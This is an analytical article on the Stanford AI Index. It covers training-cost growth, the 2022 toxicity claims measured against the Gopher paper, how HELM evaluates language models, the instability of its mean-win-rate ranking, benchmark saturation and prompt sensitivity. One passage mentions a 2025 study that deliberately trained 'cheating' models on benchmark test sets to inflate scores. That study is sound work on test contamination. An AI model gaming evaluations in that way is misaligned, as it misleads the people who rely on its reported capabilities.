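### Growth in costs

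Cottier and colleagues are more confident about the trend in costs than about the cost of any single model. For models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, amortized costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average but grew at a similar rate, 2.5-fold a year. If rental prices overstate costs by a similar factor every year, the error does not affect the growth rate. The Index's cloud-price estimates are therefore reasonable evidence that costs rose quickly, but much weaker evidence of what GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra cost.

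The growth rate also changed little as the data changed. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a June 2024 summary by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, reported a 2.4-fold rate from 45 models, and a later version of the paper reports the same rate from 41. Excluding the models trained on TPUs has a larger effect, raising the rate to about threefold.

If training costs grew 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million, a training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. But in April 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

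### Estimates since 2024

Such forecasts have become harder to test. The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training cost. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. The edition still charts training compute, on the grounds that outsiders can estimate it independently.

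*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) casts doubt on some of those outside estimates. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who has access to the real figures, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. That upper bound is only twice the Index's figure for Gemini Ultra, a 2023 model.

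backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed that the totals include the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models but not all, so the largest may have used more.

Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. If a developer has found a more efficient way to train, its model will score as well as one that took much more compute. Estimates of its training compute based on benchmark scores will then be too high, as will any cost calculated from them.

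Meanwhile, the cost of a fixed level of performance has kept falling, as it did for the image classifiers of 2022. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of using a model (not training it) to reach a given benchmark score was dropping about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

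## Evaluating language models: from single benchmarks to HELM

In 2022, the AI Index reported on language models mainly by tracking the best score on each benchmark, such as SuperGLUE, a set of English comprehension tasks, and SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages. Different systems could hold the records on different benchmarks, so the charts did not show how well any one model performed across all of them. They also showed little about the harmful text a model might produce.

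### The toxicity headline of 2022

Ngo and Sakhaee (2022) addressed harmful text in the edition's new ethics chapter, *Technical AI Ethics*. Their highlights began with the claim that language models were "more capable than ever, but also more biased." They reported that a 280-billion-parameter model showed a 29% increase in "elicited toxicity" over a 117-million-parameter model that they described as the state of the art in 2018.

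Researchers usually test language models for toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model continues each opening, and the Perspective API, an automatic classifier from Google's Jigsaw, scores the result from 0 to 1. The score estimates how likely the text is to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. A score of 0.5 or more usually counts as toxic.

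Because a model can continue the same prompt in many ways, researchers typically collect 25 continuations and report two figures. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged across prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the chance that at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or higher. Ngo and Sakhaee describe toxicity probability as how often a completion is expected to be toxic, which makes toxic completions sound more common than they are.

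The classifier makes mistakes too. The chapter notes that people who label training examples are more likely to mislabel African American English as toxic. Models altered to reduce toxicity also became disproportionately worse at predicting text in that dialect.

The 280-billion-parameter model was DeepMind's Gopher. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained six models of different sizes on the same text. The 117-million-parameter model was one of the six, so it did not date from 2018. OpenAI's first GPT, released that year, was the same size, which may explain the mistake.

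When the prompt was toxic, the larger models tended to write more toxic text, although the increase levelled off at about 7 billion parameters. The 29% is most likely a relative increase taken from the chart of these responses. The Index's version of the chart only goes up to 0.4, which leaves little room for a rise of 29 percentage points. The summary figures in the Gopher paper show much smaller changes:

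| Measure and prompt | 117 million parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Expected maximum toxicity, no prompt | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Toxicity probability, no prompt | 0.20 | 0.15 |

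Without a prompt, the largest model was slightly less toxic than the small one. For prompted text, Rae and colleagues found no clear trend with size in the summary figures, and they thought the training data probably mattered more. One of their models, with 1.4 billion parameters, had an unprompted toxicity probability of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for a model of the same size trained on C4, a filtered collection of web text. When the researchers instructed the models to be respectful and polite in conversation, toxicity no longer rose with size.

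The word "biased" in the headline is harder to defend. Rae and colleagues found no consistent link between size and gender bias, and changing "was" to "is" in their test sentences altered the result. Ngo and Sakhaee also cited StereoSet, a benchmark on which larger models chose stereotypes more often, but they listed several major flaws in that dataset. The Gopher results support only a narrower claim, that larger models match the tone of a toxic prompt more closely.

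Larger models were also better at recognizing toxicity. Rae and colleagues showed each model up to 20 labelled comments and asked it to classify new ones. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one. Gopher reached about 0.76, while the smaller models did about as well as guessing (0.5) or worse. In an article for Stanford HAI, Jack Clark suggested using large models to "police or filter other models." But Gopher performed well below classifiers built for the purpose and was biased against some groups.

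### How HELM tests a model

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues introduced HELM in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* in November 2022 because developers were testing their models on different benchmarks. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic had no tests in common. Before HELM, a model had published results for an average of only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios. The Stanford team raised that share to 96.0% by running 30 models from 12 organizations under the same conditions.

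A *scenario* is a task in a particular domain and language, such as summarizing English news articles. The 16 core scenarios cover question answering, information retrieval, summarization, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and other kinds of text classification. Another 26 look at specific skills and risks, including reasoning, copyright and disinformation. The team usually gave each model five worked examples before the test question, and measured seven things:

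| Metric | What HELM measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the answer is right, or how closely it matches a reference text |
| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence is justified: of 1,000 answers given a 70% probability, about 700 should be right |
| Robustness | The worst accuracy after small changes such as typos |
| Fairness | The worst accuracy after changes to the dialect, or to the race or gender of the people mentioned |
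| Bias | Whether generated text mentions some groups more than others or links them to particular professions |
| Toxicity | How often the Perspective API finds generated text toxic |
| Efficiency | The time and computing resources the model needs |

The team measured 98 of the 112 pairs of core scenario and metric. Most of the others make no sense, such as measuring toxicity when a model only picks an answer from a list. The whole evaluation used about 19,500 GPU hours and cost $38,001 in API fees.

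OpenAI's text-davinci-002 ranked first in accuracy, robustness and fairness. Models with downloadable weights did worse overall, but the best of them was usually within five percentage points of the best restricted model. The gap was wider on information retrieval and on tests that required a lot of factual knowledge.

### The mean win rate

Liang and colleagues compared models by how often each one beat the others. In a given scenario, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it outscores. The average over all scenarios is its *mean win rate*:

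*Mean win rate = average over scenarios of (models beaten ÷ number of other models)*

A model scores 1 if it beats every other model in every scenario and 0.5 if it wins half of its comparisons. This method can combine tests that use different scales, but each model's score depends on which other models are in the table.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with three models in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*. If model A scores 10 on each of three tests and model B scores 12, 12 and 8, B wins two of the three comparisons, so its mean win rate is 0.67 and A's is 0.33.

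Now add model C, which scores 9 on every test. On the first two tests A beats one of its two rivals, and on the last it beats both, for an average of (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67. B beats both rivals on the first two tests and neither on the last, so its average is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67. A and B are now tied, although their own scores haven't changed. Another mediocre model, D, with 9.5 on every test, puts A in front:

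| Model | Scores | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate with C | Win rate with C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| B | 12, 12, 8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 9, 9, 9 | – | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| D | 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 | – | – | 0.44 |

This also happened at the top of HELM's own ranking. Perlitz and colleagues at IBM found that text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest model changed places depending on whether Cohere's medium-sized model was included. Such reversals shouldn't be rare, because developers often release one model in several sizes with similar strengths, and each smaller version gives the larger one some easy wins.

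HELM's ranking also depends on the choice of scenarios. The IBM researchers drew many random samples from its 16 core scenarios and found that a different but equally reasonable selection could easily have put another model first. Even with every test question included, neighbouring models often swapped ranks, while models two ranks apart were much easier to separate. The ranking can therefore distinguish strong models from weak ones, but it is poor evidence that the first model is better than the second.

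### Saturation and fairness in the 2023 edition

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best systems score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2023) reported that improvements on many benchmarks had become marginal and that new benchmarks were becoming saturated faster. It pointed to HELM and BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, as more comprehensive alternatives. Stanford HAI's summary of the edition, *2023 AI Index* (2023), named ImageNet and SQuAD among the older tests that no longer seemed sufficient. Because scores on such tests are already near the maximum, small gains are weak evidence that progress has slowed.

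The ethics chapter used HELM to revise the previous year's account of toxicity. In *Technical AI Ethics*, Ngo (2023) wrote that the link between model size and toxicity had become less clear because companies now filtered their training data and adjusted their models in different ways. One such adjustment is *instruction tuning*, further training on tasks phrased as instructions. The Gopher paper had already pointed to training data as a factor, so the 2022 edition could have included this caveat.

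Another chapter highlight was "Fairer models may not be less biased." In HELM's results, models that scored better on fairness tended to have worse gender bias, with an average correlation of more than 0.5 across scenarios. This is surprising mainly because of the word "fair." HELM's fairness score is a model's accuracy after changes to the wording, so an inaccurate model cannot do well on it. Gender bias depends on how often generated text mentions men and women. This correlation across 30 very different models does not show that making a model fairer would make it more biased.

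Ngo also wrote that less gender-biased models tend to be more toxic. Liang and colleagues had reported this only for some scenarios.

The clearest trade-off in HELM, between accuracy and bias, is on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions are ambiguous because the text doesn't contain enough information to answer them, and the right response is "unknown." The most accurate model on BBQ by far was text-davinci-002, at 89.5%. But the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to the ambiguous questions leaned toward common social stereotypes.

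The chapter also shows that the form of a test can affect its result. On Winogender, which tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations correctly, three sizes of Google's PaLM scored between 3.5% and 10.8% when they had to write out the answer, while instruction-tuned models scored between 72% and 89%. Guessing between the two possible answers should give about 50%, so PaLM was probably failing to answer in the expected form, which is a different problem from gender bias.

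### The 2024 edition and responsibility tests

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2024) used three ways of comparing models in its language section. HELM ranks them across many tasks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which Google's Gemini Ultra scored about 90%, just above the human baseline. In the Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Voters can reward qualities that are hard to score automatically, but they may also prefer a confident or well-written answer that is wrong.

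In 2024 the editors dropped several of the previous year's benchmarks because of saturation. They reported that closed models had a median advantage of 24.2% over open ones on ten selected benchmarks. The 2025 edition put the gap on some benchmarks at 1.7%, down from 8%. The 24.2% figure comes from a different set of tests, so the decline from 8% to 1.7% is a better guide to the trend.

The 2024 edition concluded that robust and standardized evaluations of model responsibility were seriously lacking. The Index team checked which responsibility tests OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral had each reported for one leading model. Three of the five had reported TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. No more than two had reported any one of the other well-known tests, such as RealToxicityPrompts or BBQ. One developer had reported none of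 these tests. All five also described safety tests of their own. The finding therefore concerns what outsiders can compare, and a developer that reported no standard test may still have tested its model carefully.

The edition's use of TruthfulQA shows why it matters to test models under the same conditions. Stanford HAI wrote that GPT-4 had achieved the highest score so far, 0.6. But in 2022, HELM had already reported 62.0% for text-davinci-002, an older model. The most likely explanation is that the testers ran the benchmark or scored the answers differently.

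### Prompts, leaked questions and Stanford's role

Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a model's score. Meta's OPT-175B scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, when it rated each ending separately. When the prompt listed all the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam, it scored 30.2%, close to guessing. On another test, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% with a prompt that cut BLOOM's score from about 60% to 8.5%.

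Liang and colleagues reported these results themselves. They chose simple prompts because they wanted models to respond well to ordinary language, and they ran each test with three sets of examples. They acknowledged that a standard prompt can suit some models better than others, and recommended that developers state how their models should be evaluated. Their approach is reasonable for comparing how models handle the same request, but it makes a low HELM score weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

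Leaked test questions are harder to deal with. A model can score well from memory if its training data includes the questions and answers. The HELM team flagged every case that developers had disclosed, but most developers don't publish their training data, and the team wrote that the extent of the problem remained largely unclear. Public tests also make deliberate cheating possible. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) studied this by training "cheating" models on the test sets of all ten scenarios in a smaller version of HELM.

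A single score can also hide weaknesses that matter to a particular user. Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model ranked third in accuracy on NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, at 72.6%. When the text was altered with typos and similar changes, its score fell to 38.9%. Liang and colleagues argue that no single way of combining the results could suit everyone's values, and advise users to look first at the scenarios and metrics that matter to them. But they call single numbers useful, if reductive, and their paper ranks the models separately by each metric. The most detail is lost when others, including the AI Index, reprint only the overall ranking.

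HELM comes from the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which is part of HAI, so the Index relied on its own institute for a measure that looked independent. The HELM paper also thanks three members of the Index's 2022 steering committee. Clark and Shoham are among those thanked for access to models from Anthropic and AI21 Labs, and Manyika is among those thanked for comments on the manuscript. Google helped fund HELM.

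The results don't suggest favouritism. Anthropic's model came third for accuracy, but AI21's largest was near the bottom of the top ten, and neither of the Google models tested made the list. The team disclosed its funding and its ties to Stanford. It also published its code and all the prompts and outputs, which is a better safeguard than a promise of neutrality because others can check the work. Perlitz and colleagues, for example, based their criticism on HELM's own data.

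### Later versions and harder tests

HELM has since become a family of benchmarks. HELM-lite has ten scenarios and adds medicine, law and translation. None of the ten specifically tests for toxicity or bias, so HELM-lite covers less than the word "holistic" implies. The project also adopted a testing method from Perlitz and colleagues, who found that weaker models need far fewer questions for a rough ranking, which cuts computation by a factor of up to 200. *VHELM* (2024), a version for models that process images as well as text, still reports a mean win rate but shows the score on each dataset beside it.

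The 2025 edition found that standardized responsibility tests remained rare among major developers, though it welcomed new ones, including HELM Safety. Ordinary benchmarks meanwhile continued to saturate. In HELM's first results, the best score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 52.1%, and only two models exceeded 16%. Less than three years later, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) listed GSM8K and MMLU among the saturated tests and turned to harder ones. The best system scored 8.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test, and AI systems solved 2% of the problems on FrontierMath.

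Models soon began to score well on these benchmarks too. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

In 2024 the editors named competition-level mathematics as a field in which AI still trailed humans. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics.
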